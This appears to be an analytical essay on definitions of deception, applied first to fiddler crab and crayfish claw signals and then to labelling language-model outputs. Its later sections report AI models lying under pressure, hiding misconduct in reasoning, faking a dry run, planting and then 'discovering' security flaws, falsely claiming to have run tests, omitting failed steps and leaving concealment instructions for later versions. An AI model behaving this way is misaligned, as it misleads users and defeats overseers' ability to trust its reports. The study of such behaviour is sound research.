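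Biologists usually recognise a regrown claw by its missing teeth, but in some species there is no clear boundary between original and regrown claws. Ribeiro and colleagues measured the claws of 259 male *L. uruguayensis*. Forty-three were small and newly regrown, and the team sorted the other 216 by eye into four grades from robust to slender. Statistical models for detecting separate groups distinguished most of the newly regrown claws by their length, but did not separate robust claws from slender ones. Even intact adult males tended to have more slender claws after moulting in the laboratory, perhaps because they had too little food.

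### Weak claws in real fights

In *Dishonest signalling of fighting ability and multiple performance traits*, Lailvaux, Reaney and Backwell (2008) measured how hard 48 *U. mjoebergi* males with original claws and 38 with regrown ones could pinch a pair of metal plates, taking each crab's best of five attempts. The original claws closed harder, both in absolute terms and relative to their length. Because these crabs often fight inside burrows, the team also measured how well 90 males resisted being pulled out of an artificial burrow by a thread glued to their shells. Males with regrown claws resisted as well as those with original claws.

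The researchers then recorded who won when burrowless males fought residents in the field.

| Resident's claw | Intruder's claw | Fights that the resident won |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 92 of 98 (94%) |
| Original | Regrown | 38 of 44 (86%) |
| Regrown | Original | 24 of 34 (71%) |

A regrown claw was a handicap for residents but not for intruders. Lailvaux and colleagues explain that intruders can choose their opponents, while residents have to face every challenger. Males usually fight rivals with claws of about the same size, and an intruder with a regrown claw probably has a larger body than a resident whose original claw is equally long.

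Potential challengers do not seem to recognise the weaker claws. In half an hour of observation, Reaney and colleagues saw wandering males challenge 28 of 77 residents with regrown claws (36%) and 27 of 86 with original ones (31%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Backwell and colleagues likewise found that rivals in *U. annulipes* do not single out males with regrown claws, although the rivals would probably win.

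Males behave differently after regrowing a claw. Reaney's team released 44 size-matched pairs away from their burrows, each with one male with an original claw and one with a regrown claw. Of the males with original claws, 30 gained a new burrow by evicting another male. Of those with regrown claws, 26 avoided fighting another male by evicting a female or taking an empty burrow. Males with regrown claws also kept their burrows for less time. In 20 of 27 other size-matched pairs, the male with the regrown claw left first.

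For *Fighting with an unreliable weapon*, Muramatsu and Koga filmed 138 fights among male *Uca lactea* on a Japanese mudflat. Of the 139 fighters, 29 had regrown claws. These males tended to fight smaller opponents and to surrender if the fight escalated, but they still won 41.7% of their fights against males with original claws. Males with original claws won 42.9% of their fights against opponents whose regrown claws were longer than their own, and one evicted a resident whose claw was 42.7% longer than his.

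Muramatsu and Koga interpret this persistence as a tactic against bluffing. A male cannot tell which kind of claw his opponent has, so he tests larger opponents in case they are weak. If so, rivals have adjusted to the presence of bluffers, as a calibrated receiver should. But males with original claws might persist just as much in a population where few males bluff, and the Japanese study had no such population for comparison.

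### Crayfish that rarely test each other's strength

A crayfish's hard shell also hides its claw muscles, so an opponent can see the size of a claw but not its strength. Wilson, Angilletta and colleagues (2007), in *Dishonest Signals of Strength in Male Slender Crayfish*, measured claw size and strength in 32 male *Cherax dispar* and then ran a tournament. A male scored two points for winning a fight and one if his opponent retreated without fighting. Males with larger claws scored higher, but claw strength made no difference.

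Most encounters ended without contact. In ten fights between males of similar size, the winners had stronger claws, but not significantly larger ones. Wilson and colleagues conclude that large claws serve more to intimidate than to fight. They also tested claw muscle from eight males and eight females. The males' muscle produced about half as much force per unit of cross-sectional area as the females', which suggests that males put more into claw size than into muscle quality.

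*Social control of unreliable signals of strength* found that in the crayfish *Cherax destructor*, claws of a given size varied widely in strength in both sexes. In females of the related *C. dispar*, claw size is a good guide to strength, so the *C. destructor* result counts against the idea that unreliable claws are a product of competition between males. In contests among 43 male and 36 female *C. destructor*, each of which met four opponents, dominance depended on both claw size and strength in males, but only on claw size in females.

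The proposed explanation is that males test one another by fighting, while females rely mainly on display. Males did fight more often, which fits the first claim well. But females settled about as many contests by fighting as by display, and oddly, strength didn't help them in those fights.

### What a rival learns from a large claw

Whether a regrown claw is misleading depends first on which states of the world it is supposed to distinguish. Suppose 20% of male crabs have regrown claws, which grow to the same sizes as original ones and look the same. If the states are "original" and "regrown", a calibrated rival gives "regrown" a probability of 0.20 both before and after he sees a large claw. The display doesn't change his accuracy, so it isn't deceptive on the accuracy-based definition. It also contains no misinformation in Skyrms's sense.

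In the Darwin population, a male with a regrown claw might even leave his rival slightly better informed about the claw. Regrown claws are more common among large males there, so a rival who sees only that a male is large should raise the probability that his claw is regrown from 0.074 to 0.107. If the claw is regrown, the rival's inaccuracy falls from 3.76 bits to 3.22.

The result changes if the states are "strong" and "weak". The following shares are invented.

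| | Large claw | Small claw |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 50% | 5% |
| Weak | 15% | 30% |

Before he sees the claw, a calibrated rival gives "weak" a probability of 0.45. If the claw is large,

P(weak | large claw) = 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.50) = 0.23

When a weak male displays a large claw, the probability his rival assigns to the male being weak therefore falls by about half. The rival's inaccuracy rises from 1.15 to 2.12 bits under the logarithmic rule and from 0.61 to 1.18 under the Brier rule, so the weak male has misled him.

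Suppose also that a rival beats weak males and loses to strong ones, gaining 2 if he wins a burrow and losing 1 if he is beaten. He should attack if the chance that the resident is weak exceeds one in three. He would therefore attack if he couldn't see the claw, but would retreat from a large one. A fully informed rival would attack the weak male and take his burrow, so the display also meets all of Skyrms's conditions for deception.

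"Strong" and "weak" seem better states than "original claw" and "regrown claw", because the rule that merges states calling for the same act gives this division. A rival should attack a weak male and avoid a strong one, whether the claw is original or regrown. The claw's origin matters to the rival only as evidence of strength.

Without that rule, dividing the states more finely could change the verdict again. Suppose that in every hundred males, 12 of the 15 weak males with large claws have regrown them, as have three of the 30 weak males with small claws. If the three states are "strong", "weak with an original claw" and "weak with a regrown claw", a large claw raises the probability of the last from 0.15 to 0.18. When a male with a large regrown claw displays it, his rival becomes more accurate by the logarithmic rule (the penalty falls from 2.74 bits to 2.44) but less accurate by the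 Brier rule (the penalty rises from 1.12 to 1.26). The two rules disagree for the same reason they disagreed about fireflies where mates are plentiful.

McWhirter's misuse test is less sensitive to the choice of states. Even if regrown and original claws are equally large, someone who knew that a particular male's claw was regrown would assign "regrown" a probability of 1 instead of 0.20. The male therefore misuses the display relative to the whole population, and he deceives his rival if a fully informed rival would have attacked. In *U. annulipes*, a regrown claw never becomes robust, so a male doesn't alternate between honest and misleading displays as a mantis shrimp does.

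Under Godfrey-Smith's test, weak males' use of large claws is non-maintaining in this example. Rivals should stop retreating once more than a third of large claws are weak, and that share would reach 47% if every weak male had a large claw.

Applying the test to regrown claws shows how much bluffing a population can support. Suppose that rivals would beat every male with a regrown claw and lose to every other male. Where 7.4% of claws are regrown, a rival does better to retreat if the harm from a defeat exceeds about 8% of the burrow's value. Where 44% are regrown, the harm has to exceed about 79%. If rivals in *U. annulipes* are right to be cautious, either fights there do serious harm or many regrown claws are strong enough to win.

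### When size is no guide to strength

The next table keeps the share of weak males at 45% and the share of large claws at 65%, but varies how many males are both weak and large-clawed. The last two columns give a calibrated rival's inaccuracy after he sees a large claw on a weak male. Before he sees the claw, his inaccuracy is 1.15 bits by the logarithmic rule and 0.61 by the Brier rule.

| Males that are weak with large claws | Chance of "weak" after seeing a large claw | Logarithmic inaccuracy | Brier inaccuracy |
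|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.15 | 2.70 | 1.43 |
| 15% | 0.23 | 2.12 | 1.18 |
| 29.25% | 0.45 | 1.15 | 0.61 |
| 35% | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.43 |

A weak male with a large claw misleads his rival most when such males are rare. When their share reaches 29.25%, a large claw is as likely to be weak as any other, so it does not change what a calibrated rival expects and cannot mislead him. Biologists often call the claw a dishonest signal when its size correlates poorly with its strength, but under the accuracy-based definition, a claw whose size had no correlation with its strength would deceive no calibrated rival.

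A large claw's supposed strength would also give such a rival no reason to retreat. Male slender crayfish do retreat from large claws, so at least one part of this description must be wrong for them. They may be badly calibrated, or claw size may still weakly indicate strength, which could be enough to decide a contest if the likely gains and losses from fighting are nearly equal.

Wilson and colleagues also mention that a large claw might help a male to push his opponent or make him harder to grip. The relevant states would then be "would win" and "would lose", and a large claw might be a fairly honest signal of them even if it closed weakly. Their ten size-matched fights can't test this, because the opponents' claws were about equally large. The dominance scores from the tournament can't test it either, because an opponent's retreat counted as a victory, and opponents may retreat from large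 claws whether or not those claws help in a fight. A useful test would be escalated fights between males whose claws are equally strong but differ in size.

Lailvaux and colleagues call a fiddler crab's regrown claw a dishonest signal of both closing force and resistance to pulling, but their results suggest that it misleads rivals only about closing force. With body size held constant, the length of an original claw predicted both, while the length of a regrown claw predicted neither to a statistically significant degree. Regrown claws close with less force than a rival would expect from their length. But males with regrown claws resisted pulling as well as males with original claws of the same length, so a rival who used claw length to estimate that resistance would be right on average about both groups. For resistance, the regrown claw may be uninformative, adding nothing to what the rival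 can learn from the male's body, without being misleading.

The evidence that the length of a regrown claw doesn't indicate its closing force is weak. With body size held constant, the estimated effect of claw length on closing force was 0.064 (standard error 0.026) for original claws and 0.041 (standard error 0.024) for regrown ones. Only the first is statistically significant, but the difference between them is well within the margin of error. When body size is allowed to vary, longer regrown claws do close harder than shorter ones.

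Closing force varies continuously, so whether a claw counts as weak depends on the opponent. Suppose an original claw closes with 10 units of force, a regrown claw of the same length closes with 7, and the stronger claw always wins. A rival with 5 units would lose to either, so a male who frightens him off with the regrown claw hasn't misled him about who would win. A rival with 8 units would beat the regrown claw, so he may have been misled if he retreats. The Japanese males with regrown claws tended to fight smaller opponents, and may therefore have bluffed less often than their claw type suggests. But they also tended to give up when a fight escalated, which suggests that many couldn't have carried out the threat even against a smaller male.

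### A bluff or a cheap replacement

Under some definitions, whether a weak claw is deceptive also depends on why it exists. Artiga and Paternotte, for example, require a deceptive trait to have the function of causing a false representation by copying something else. If a male grows a weak claw only because he lacks the resources to grow a strong one, his rivals' mistakes are a side effect, and the claw isn't deceptive on this view, even if it often wins him burrows.

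Reaney and colleagues favour something like this explanation. They suggest that males presumably cannot regrow an exact copy of the lost claw and so make "the best of a bad job". Replacing a claw does seem to take a lot of resources. In Ribeiro's laboratory experiment, young males that had lost a claw grew less than intact ones, and adults that had lost one became slightly smaller. A weak claw may also take less energy to maintain. *It's costly to be honest* measured the energy needed to maintain claw muscle in *U. vomeris* and in slender crayfish. In the crabs, muscle in both kinds of claw uses oxygen at about the same rate, so a claw with less muscle should use less energy overall.

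A shortage of energy can explain why the new claw is weak, but not why it is so long, since a male with little energy could grow a short, sturdy claw instead. He restores the length first, which suggests that length is valuable to him even without the strength that usually goes with it.

Deterring rivals is only one possible reason for a male to regrow a long, light claw. *Evolutionary variation in the mechanics of fiddler crab claws* points out that males use the large claw for both signalling and fighting. Females prefer long claws, and waving a heavy one takes energy, so a claw for signalling should be large and light, while a claw for fighting should be short and heavy. Across fiddler crab species, claws that are long for their mass tend to be weaker, though some other variable could explain this. On this account, a male with a long, light regrown claw regains his ability to signal but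 is less able to fight.

Evidence from courtship only partly supports the idea that regrown claws are light so that males can wave them with less energy. Reaney's team saw females approach 11 of 77 males with regrown claws but only 3 of 86 with original ones, although both kinds of male waved at the same rate. In a Japanese population of *U. lactea*, however, males with regrown claws waved less often than males with original claws. If the idea were right, one would expect them to wave at least as often.

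Reaney's team saw 33 males mate, and none had a regrown claw. The team suggests that females reject the poorer burrows of males with regrown claws, but these matings are weak evidence for that. Regrown claws occurred on 7.4% of males, so a random sample of 33 males would include no regrown claws about 8% of the time.

The claw may also protect its owner from predators. *Fiddler crab claws work as a deflection antipredator defence* reports experiments in which the claw's colour drew attacks away from the body. A large claw would be useful for this even if it were weak. This benefit would come from how predators respond, so it wouldn't be evidence that the claw's function is to mislead other males.

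The University of Queensland (2012) reported that male fiddler crabs with few competitors grow large but relatively weak claws, and quoted a researcher as saying that this is ultimately "because they can get away with it". This difference between populations fits a deceptive function, since fewer fights give rivals fewer chances to expose the bluff. It also fits an explanation without deception, since a male that seldom fights has less use for muscle and might grow a weak claw to save energy even if no rival ever misjudged it.

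In *L. uruguayensis*, Ribeiro and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with more slender claws where crabs were crowded. They suggest that crowded males have less energy to spare and lose more claws to birds. Crowding also seemed to make slender claws more of a disadvantage, since males that mated had more robust claws than expected for their size at high densities but not at low ones. That agrees with the Queensland team's idea that a weak claw is less of a disadvantage when a male has few competitors. Unlike the Queensland team, however, Ribeiro's team judged claws by their shape and did not test their strength.

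Male slender crayfish may be a better case for a deceptive function, because their claw muscle is much weaker for its size than the females'. But Wilson and colleagues note that males often lose claws in fights and may regrow the shell before the muscle. The difference between the sexes could therefore partly reflect how often each regrows a claw.

### What must be no accident

Under the accuracy-based definition, the claw need not have evolved to mislead rivals, as long as the misleading display occurs because it benefits the claw's owner, rather than by accident. If a bird pulls off a crab's claw, the weakness of the replacement is an accident, but the crab may still display the new claw because rivals retreat from it. The display could then meet the definition's no-accident condition even if the weakness doesn't.

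The benefit to weak males may not explain even their display. Most males have original claws and profit from showing them honestly. Selection might therefore maintain the display in all males, including those with regrown claws, even if weak males gained nothing from it. The weak males' displays would then be a by-product too.

These males don't seem to simply follow the same rules as other males, because they avoid situations that expose a weak claw. In Japan, they tended to fight smaller opponents, and also ones whose large claw was on the opposite side, which probably makes it harder for the two crabs to interlock claws. In Australia, they often found burrows without fighting a male. Selection or learning has probably adapted their behaviour to the weak claw. On the accuracy-based definition, that makes their displays deceptive when they mislead a rival about strength, but it doesn't show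 that the claw itself has a deceptive function.

Nobody seems to have done the experiments that would settle the second question. The simplest would compare the large claw with limbs not used in threats, such as the legs and the small feeding claw. If these also grow back long and thin, the new claw's shape may just result from how these animals regenerate limbs. Another experiment would give males as much food as they could eat while they regrew a claw. If they still restored length before muscle, a shortage of energy would be a poor explanation.

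Researchers could also lengthen or shorten the tips of regrown claws and record which crabs approach. If females responded to the change and rivals didn't, the length would probably serve courtship. If rivals responded, researchers would still need to find out whether the rivals' mistakes help to maintain the long, weak claw. *L. uruguayensis* would be a good species for this, because its full-size claws vary continuously from robust to slender. If the claw's function is to deceive rivals, then among males that put the same amount of material into a new claw, those with longer, weaker claws should keep their burrows for longer, but lose this advantage when rivals test them by fighting.

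## What these verdicts mean for labelling the outputs of language models

The developer of a language model can change which outputs it rewards in training and see whether the model still produces deceptive ones. Nobody has run the equivalent experiment on fiddler crabs, which would mean changing what a male gains from a long, weak claw to see whether he still grows one. But the developer's experiment requires someone to label the deceptive outputs first. Those labels also go into benchmark scores and safety reports, and sometimes back into training, so a definition that gives an odd verdict on a firefly could also mislabel many reports from a coding assistant.

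### Why researchers leave intention out

*When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) defines deception as a misrepresentation of the truth that can bring about some behaviour in the recipient, typically to the deceiver's benefit. The definition leaves out intent because researchers have not settled whether it is useful to attribute intentions to language models. Researchers who study animals have the same problem, so the paper borrows a functional account from them, citing Krstić. It then studies the models with signalling games, which Krstić considers too narrow a basis for a general theory. This is less of a conflict than it seems, because a language model's text is a signal under any account.

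Leaving intention out also helps with sorting risks. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) discusses Park and colleagues' definition of deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of an outcome other than the truth. This definition groups flattery, strategic play in games and people's malicious use of AI-generated text together because they can do similar harm. The paper accepts the definition for sorting risks but finds it too coarse to explain why a model produced an output. For example, a model may repeat a misconception only because its training made the false wording more likely than the true one.

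Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, take their definition from the theory of animal signals. An output is deceptive if the receiver's response benefits or could benefit the system, the response is rational given what the receiver believes, and that belief differs from the system's own. The definition is supposed to work without presupposing mental states, but nobody can apply the last condition without deciding what the system believes. That condition also allows a true statement to be deceptive. If an assistant wrongly believes a test failed and reports that it passed, the user ends up with a true belief, but the report still counts as deceptive.

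The survey uses three signs to distinguish deception from hallucination, in which a model makes something up without any strategy. Deceptive output becomes more likely when it benefits the system, it recurs in similar situations, and it changes what the receiver believes and does. The first two signs serve roughly the same purpose as Fallis and Lewis's requirement that a misleading signal not be accidental.

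### Definitions that keep belief or intention

In 2023, Ward and colleagues defined deception for AI systems in terms of intention and belief. As *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) states their definition, S deceives T about a proposition if

- S intentionally causes T's decision or action;
- T believes the proposition, and it is false;
- S does not believe that the proposition is true.

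The 2026 paper calls this definition functional, which is odd because it mentions intention and belief. The paper's version for algorithms fits the name better. In that version, a person "accepts" a proposition by acting as though it were true, and an algorithm deceives if it causes someone to accept a false proposition while not itself operating as though the proposition were true. For example, an assistant that reports having run some tests, but runs them for the first time when the user asks for the results, wasn't operating as though it had already run them.

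*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that contradicts what the speaker believes, made with the intent that the receiver accept it. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a fact that a model can be asked about directly, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. One prompt gives the model a reason to say something false, perhaps in a press statement. Other prompts ask about the same fact neutrally three times, and add two indirect questions if the question has a yes-or-no answer. If the neutral answers agree, the benchmark treats them as the model's belief. A second language model works out which answer each response gives, and a program compares the answers. The results matched human labels 86.4% of the time on a set of 150 examples.

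Ren and colleagues list lie rates for ten models, from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Developers have since replaced all of these models. Those trained with more computing power answered neutral prompts more accurately but tended to lie more. This still matters for definitions, because a benchmark that only checked answers against the facts would have ranked many of the models in the opposite order.

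MASK measures whether a model contradicts itself under pressure. It does not check for intent, which Ren and colleagues say they build into the situations. They have some evidence that these contradictions amount to lying. When they took GPT-4o out of its role and asked whether it had lied, its answers agreed with the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of cases. But a model that writes a false press statement because the prompt asks for one may be helping its user to deceive the public, and it isn't obvious that the intention is the model's.

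The benchmark is also lenient in some ways. It excludes lies of omission, and it doesn't count an answer as a lie if the answer is evasive or the model has no consistent belief. Since the honesty score is one minus the lie rate, a model that evaded every question would get a perfect score.

Some researchers look for intention in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on scheming AI with earlier attempts to teach apes language, defines deception as an attempt to mislead another agent with untrue information. One of its examples is a model that managed a fictional stock portfolio, traded on an insider tip and then had to report to its manager. In some runs, the model wrote in its reasoning that it could not admit to using the tip and would reply in a way that raised no suspicion.

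Few outputs come with such clear evidence, and it may be getting scarcer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra can control its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. If a label depends on finding an admission in the reasoning, a model can appear more honest just by writing fewer admissions.

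### What developers count

Developers publish system cards with their major models, describing what each model can do and how it performed in safety tests. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third party's summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, the card counts as honesty asserting only what the model believes, expressing appropriate uncertainty, and not creating false impressions through framing or omission. "Honesty" here covers both kinds of definition, since the first property depends on what the model believes and the last depends on the effect on the reader.

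According to *Section 4a* of the same summary, automated monitoring found dishonest behaviour in fewer than 0.0002% of cases. In one case, the model claimed to be doing a dry run, a rehearsal that should change nothing, but actually posted a comment on the code-sharing site GitHub. In another, it inserted security flaws into code and then pretended to discover them. The rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model had something to hide. If it had something to hide in one case in 10,000, a rate of 0.0002% would mean that it behaved dishonestly in 2% of those cases.

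OpenAI counts particular kinds of output, which a grader can label without asking what the model intended. Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, reports that GPT-5.5 gave overconfident answers and pretended to be human more often than the model before it, but presented partial answers as complete and fabricated the results of tools much less often. OpenAI thought that false positives might explain the increases. For Astra, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks and found about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as for Sol. Serious misaligned behaviour is a wider category than deception, so the figure can't be compared with Anthropic's. OpenAI also warns that models sometimes recognise tests, and that finding no failures in tests does not show that a model is reliable elsewhere.

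### "I ran the tests"

Consider an example with invented numbers, in which a coding assistant is supposed to run tests on all the code it writes. In 72% of tasks, it runs them and says so. In another 8%, it tries, the tests don't run, and it still says "I ran the tests". In the remaining 20%, it says that it didn't try.

| What happened | Chance before the report | Chance after "I ran the tests" |
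|---|---|---|
| The tests ran | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| The assistant tried, but the tests did not run | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| The assistant did not try | 0.20 | 0 |

When the report is false, it raises a calibrated user's probability for the true state from 0.08 to 0.10, much as a *Photuris* reply makes a *Photuris* more probable. Her inaccuracy falls from 3.64 bits to 3.32 under the logarithmic rule, so by that measure the report doesn't mislead her and isn't deceptive. Under the Brier rule, it rises from 1.40 to 1.62, so the report does mislead her.

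The logarithmic verdict gets stranger if the assistant improves. Suppose its developer halves the false reports, so that the assistant admits the failure in the other 4% of tasks. A false report now lowers the probability of the true state from 0.08 to 0.05 and raises the inaccuracy from 3.64 bits to 4.25. Someone labelling outputs by the logarithmic rule would find no deceptive reports per 100 tasks before the improvement and four after it.

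A definition based on false content avoids this, because whether the sentence is false doesn't depend on what the user expects. It's also much easier to apply here than to the fireflies, since English already gives "I ran the tests" a meaning and nobody has to work it out from how the assistant uses the sentence. But a false sentence may be an honest mistake. If the assistant misread an old log, the sentence is false but doesn't have the function of misleading anyone, so it wouldn't be deceptive under Artiga and Paternotte's definition.

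Skyrms's definition also flags the false reports if the assistant benefits from them. The 72 true reports in each 100 tasks also raise the probability of a failed attempt, so only the definition's payoff conditions keep them from counting as deceptive, as with honest *Photinus* replies. Nobody knows what a language model's payoffs are, but a researcher who dropped the payoff conditions for that reason would label 80 reports deceptive, including the 72 true ones.

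The user's payoffs are easier to estimate. If running the tests herself takes 1 unit of her time and accepting untested code does 5 units of harm on average, she should run them when the chance that the assistant hasn't done so is above 0.20. The report lowers that chance from 0.28 to 0.10, so she accepts the code. When the report is false, she would have done better to run the tests.

A failed attempt and no attempt require the same response from her, so the rule that merges states requiring the same act would combine them into "not run". The false report then lowers the probability of the true state from 0.28 to 0.10 and misleads her under both rules. But if a failed attempt meant that she had to repair the test software, the two states would require different acts and the rules would disagree again. The label on the assistant's report would then depend on what repairs the user might have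 to make.

Godfrey-Smith's test also depends on whether we merge the states. She should stop accepting the reports once more than one in five is false, which happens when the assistant gives false reports on more than 18% of tasks. The assistant already gives the report every time it tries and fails, so it cannot give it more often in that state. As with harmless mimics, the use is therefore non-maintaining only if the states are merged, here into "not run".

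These difficulties matter little if the user trusts every report. She gives "the tests ran" a probability of 1, so when the report is false, her inaccuracy is infinite under the logarithmic rule and 2, the maximum, under the Brier rule. The false reports then mislead her however one divides the states.

She is also more realistic than the calibrated user. If one report in ten is false, a user who checks ten of them has a 35% chance of finding no errors. Even if she learns the right rate, it may change with the next version of the assistant, as the rates of fabricated tool results and overconfident answers did with GPT-5.5. A definition that judges outputs by their effect on a calibrated user therefore relies on a kind of user who may be very rare.

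### A guess worded like knowledge

Language models often state guesses as confidently as well-supported claims. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that training and testing encourage this by rewarding guesses over admissions of uncertainty. If a right answer scores one point and anything else scores zero, a guess with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right was above one half. Kalai and colleagues want the main existing benchmarks to change their scoring, because adding more hallucination tests would leave the incentive in place.

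"Why Language Models Hallucinate" explains hallucinations as statistical errors made worse by incentives that reward guessing. Whether the guesses are deceptive is a separate question that depends partly on whom they mislead. A grader with an answer key gives a point only for a right answer, however confidently a wrong one is worded. The incentive therefore explains why a model guesses but not why it words the guess so confidently, unless graders also penalise hedged answers that are right. Under a definition that requires a deceptive signal to have the function of misleading, the user's false impression would be a by-product, and the guess would not count as deception.

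Chen and colleagues' signs of strategy could lead to the opposite verdict. If a model consistently guesses more often where guessing is rewarded, and its guesses change what users do, those guesses could have all three signs. A guess could then count as deceptive under their definition even though no grader rewarded the model for misleading anyone.

*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) measured how well models' wording warns readers about mistakes. Models used a hedge, such as "probably", in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedging carried a little information, since 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2% of unhedged ones.

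At those rates, about 44% of all the answers were wrong. A calibrated reader with no other evidence who sees an unhedged answer therefore lowers their probability of a mistake from 0.44 to 0.40. If the answer is wrong, the reader's inaccuracy rises from 1.17 bits to 1.31 by the logarithmic rule and from 0.62 to 0.71 by the Brier rule, so the confident wording misleads this reader slightly. A reader who assumes that an unhedged answer has only a 5% chance of being wrong has a much higher inaccuracy for the same wrong answer, 4.32 bits.

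The same study gave models questions that left out what they referred to, so a model had to guess what the user meant before answering. The models attempted 471 answers and got 52.0% of them wrong. They first stated what they had assumed, or pointed out that something was missing, in only 27 answers.

Definitions based on belief disagree about such guesses. Ward and colleagues require only that the speaker not believe the proposition, which is true of someone who doesn't know the answer. MASK requires a statement that contradicts a belief, so if a model's neutral answers vary from one attempt to the next, it has no belief to contradict and its guess isn't a lie. Testing for false content picks out only the wrong guesses, but a lucky guess gives the same false impression that the model knew the answer.

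A model may also be confident because it has misjudged its own evidence. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes an assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 on biological research tasks, which found it poorly calibrated about how novel its ideas were. If the model takes a minor variation for a new idea, its confident report is a mistake rather than a guess presented as knowledge, though a reader would see the same words in either case.

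### A summary that has to merge cases

A short summary can't preserve every distinction. Suppose an assistant summarises customer complaints for a manager and has room for only one word on each. Of 100 complaints, the company settled 72 with a refund and eight with a replacement, and 20 are still open. The assistant writes "settled" for the 80 refunds and replacements and "open" for the rest.

These are the same proportions as in the test reports. When the assistant writes "settled" for a replacement, the probability of the true state rises from 0.08 to 0.10, and the logarithmic and Brier rules give conflicting verdicts, as before. But "settled" is true of a replacement, whereas "I ran the tests" is false when the tests did not run. An accuracy rule that uses only the probabilities of these states must give both outputs the same verdict. Distinguishing them requires either the meaning of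 the words or a reason for dividing the states differently in the two cases.

Skyrms's definition can also separate them, using payoffs. If the assistant and the manager have the same interests, the assistant can never do better than it would if she knew everything, so its summaries cannot be deceptive, however much they merge. This no longer holds if their interests differ at all. *Deception as cooperation* (Martínez 2019) shows that Skyrms's definition can then count a fair compromise as deception.

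Martínez starts from Skyrms's game with three equally likely states, in which the sender uses the same signal for the first two so that the receiver will choose a compromise act. He treats sender and receiver as joint designers of a code that turns states into acts. Each party's distortion is zero when the act gives that party its highest payoff in the game and one when the act gives its lowest. A good code keeps both distortions low, and the best codes are those in which neither party's distortion could be reduced without increasing the other's.

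| Code | Sender's average payoff | Receiver's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the sender | 10 | 8.67 |
| Halfway | 7.33 | 9.33 |
| Best for the receiver | 4.67 | 10 |

The halfway code gives each party a payoff midway between its best and worst results in the table. The sender can produce it by using a particular signal in 70% of cases of the first state and 30% of cases of the second, if the receiver responds to that signal with the compromise act. When the sender uses the signal in the second state, the probability of that state falls from 0.33 to 0.30. The sender gets 10 and the receiver gets 8, whereas if the receiver were fully informed, the sender would get 2 and the receiver 10. The signal is therefore deceptive by Skyrms's definition, even though it belongs to a code that two parties might have agreed on as fair. It also increases the receiver's inaccuracy by both the logarithmic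 rule (from 1.58 bits to 1.74) and the Brier rule (from 0.67 to 0.98), so switching to the accuracy-based definition would not easily avoid the verdict.

Martínez objects to calling such signals manipulative, since the receiver also influences the sender by choosing how to respond, but he doesn't conclude that Skyrms's definition is wrong. He judges the code as a whole, because an individual signal makes sense only as part of it. He does not discuss summaries, but applying his approach to them would mean judging an assistant's general practice of merging cases before labelling any one summary.

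The amount of merging is a poor guide to whether the merging is fair. In Skyrms's game, the best code for the sender and the best code for the receiver both carry 0.92 bits of information about the states, but they differ in which two states they merge. Similarly, two summaries of equal length may preserve different distinctions. An online shop's assistant might merge "arrived late" and "broke within a week" into "a few complaints" while preserving the difference between four and five stars.

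*Comment on "Deception as Cooperation"*, a blog post, accepts that senders and receivers have different interests in what a signal should merge. It still distinguishes maps optimised to show what matters for a decision from maps optimised to control another person's decision. The shop's summary looks like the second kind, because it hides a difference that would change what a customer buys. The manager's summary may be the first kind, if she does the same thing after a refund as after a replacement. Asking which kind a summary is seems better than asking whether it raises the probability of something false, because almost any summary does that.

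### A report that leaves out a failed step

An assistant has to update a database, and its first step is to make a backup. The backup fails, but the update works. The assistant reports only that it has updated the database, which is true.

Suppose that backups fail one time in ten. If this assistant never mentions a failed backup, its silence leaves a calibrated user as accurate as before, just as not seeing a moth does for a bird that knows it could never see one. If the assistant mentions half the failures, its silence lowers the user's probability of a failure from 0.10 to 0.05. When a backup has failed, this raises the user's inaccuracy from 3.32 bits to 4.25 by the logarithmic rule and from 1.62 to 1.80 by the Brier rule. The accuracy-based definition would therefore count the assistant as deceptive if it mentions half the failures but not if it mentions none.

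Most users would assume that a report mentions anything important that went wrong, as a colleague's would, so both assistants' silence misleads them. One could also say that the report conveys something false, since a list of completed steps normally suggests that nothing else needs attention. False content would then include what a reader may reasonably infer from the words, as well as what they literally mean. The label would fit better, but graders would have more to disagree about.

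MASK excludes this case by design, while Chen and colleagues explicitly include strategic silence. OpenAI's category of partial answers presented as complete would cover the report if the user had asked for a backup. Anyone comparing honesty scores from different sources needs to know which of these rules each score uses, because a model could improve one score through omissions that another would penalise.

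Sometimes there is other evidence that an omission is not an oversight. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, while in training, repeatedly wrote instructions for its later iterations on how to conceal mistakes from testers. If a model follows such an instruction and leaves out a mistake, it does so because the omission hides the mistake. The report about the database doesn't show by itself whether its omission has the same explanation.

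### Standing in for benefit, receiver and population

A *Photuris* female gains a meal, but it's less clear what a language model gains from a false report. The closest equivalent is probably training reward. Reward-based training makes outputs more likely if they earn more reward than the alternatives, much as behaviours spread under the replicator dynamics. This comparison gives "no accident" a fairly exact meaning. A misleading output is no accident if outputs like it became common because they earned more reward.

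Suppose that in training, a report the grader accepts earns 1, a false report the grader detects earns 0, and an honest admission that the tests did not run earns 0.5. If graders detect a quarter of the false reports, false reports earn 0.75 on average, so training favours them over admissions. If graders detect three-quarters, false reports earn 0.25 on average, so training discourages them. Two assistants could then give the same user the same false sentence, one because graders had rewarded it and the other even though training had discouraged it. Only the first would be deceptive on this account, and the user couldn't tell which assistant she had.

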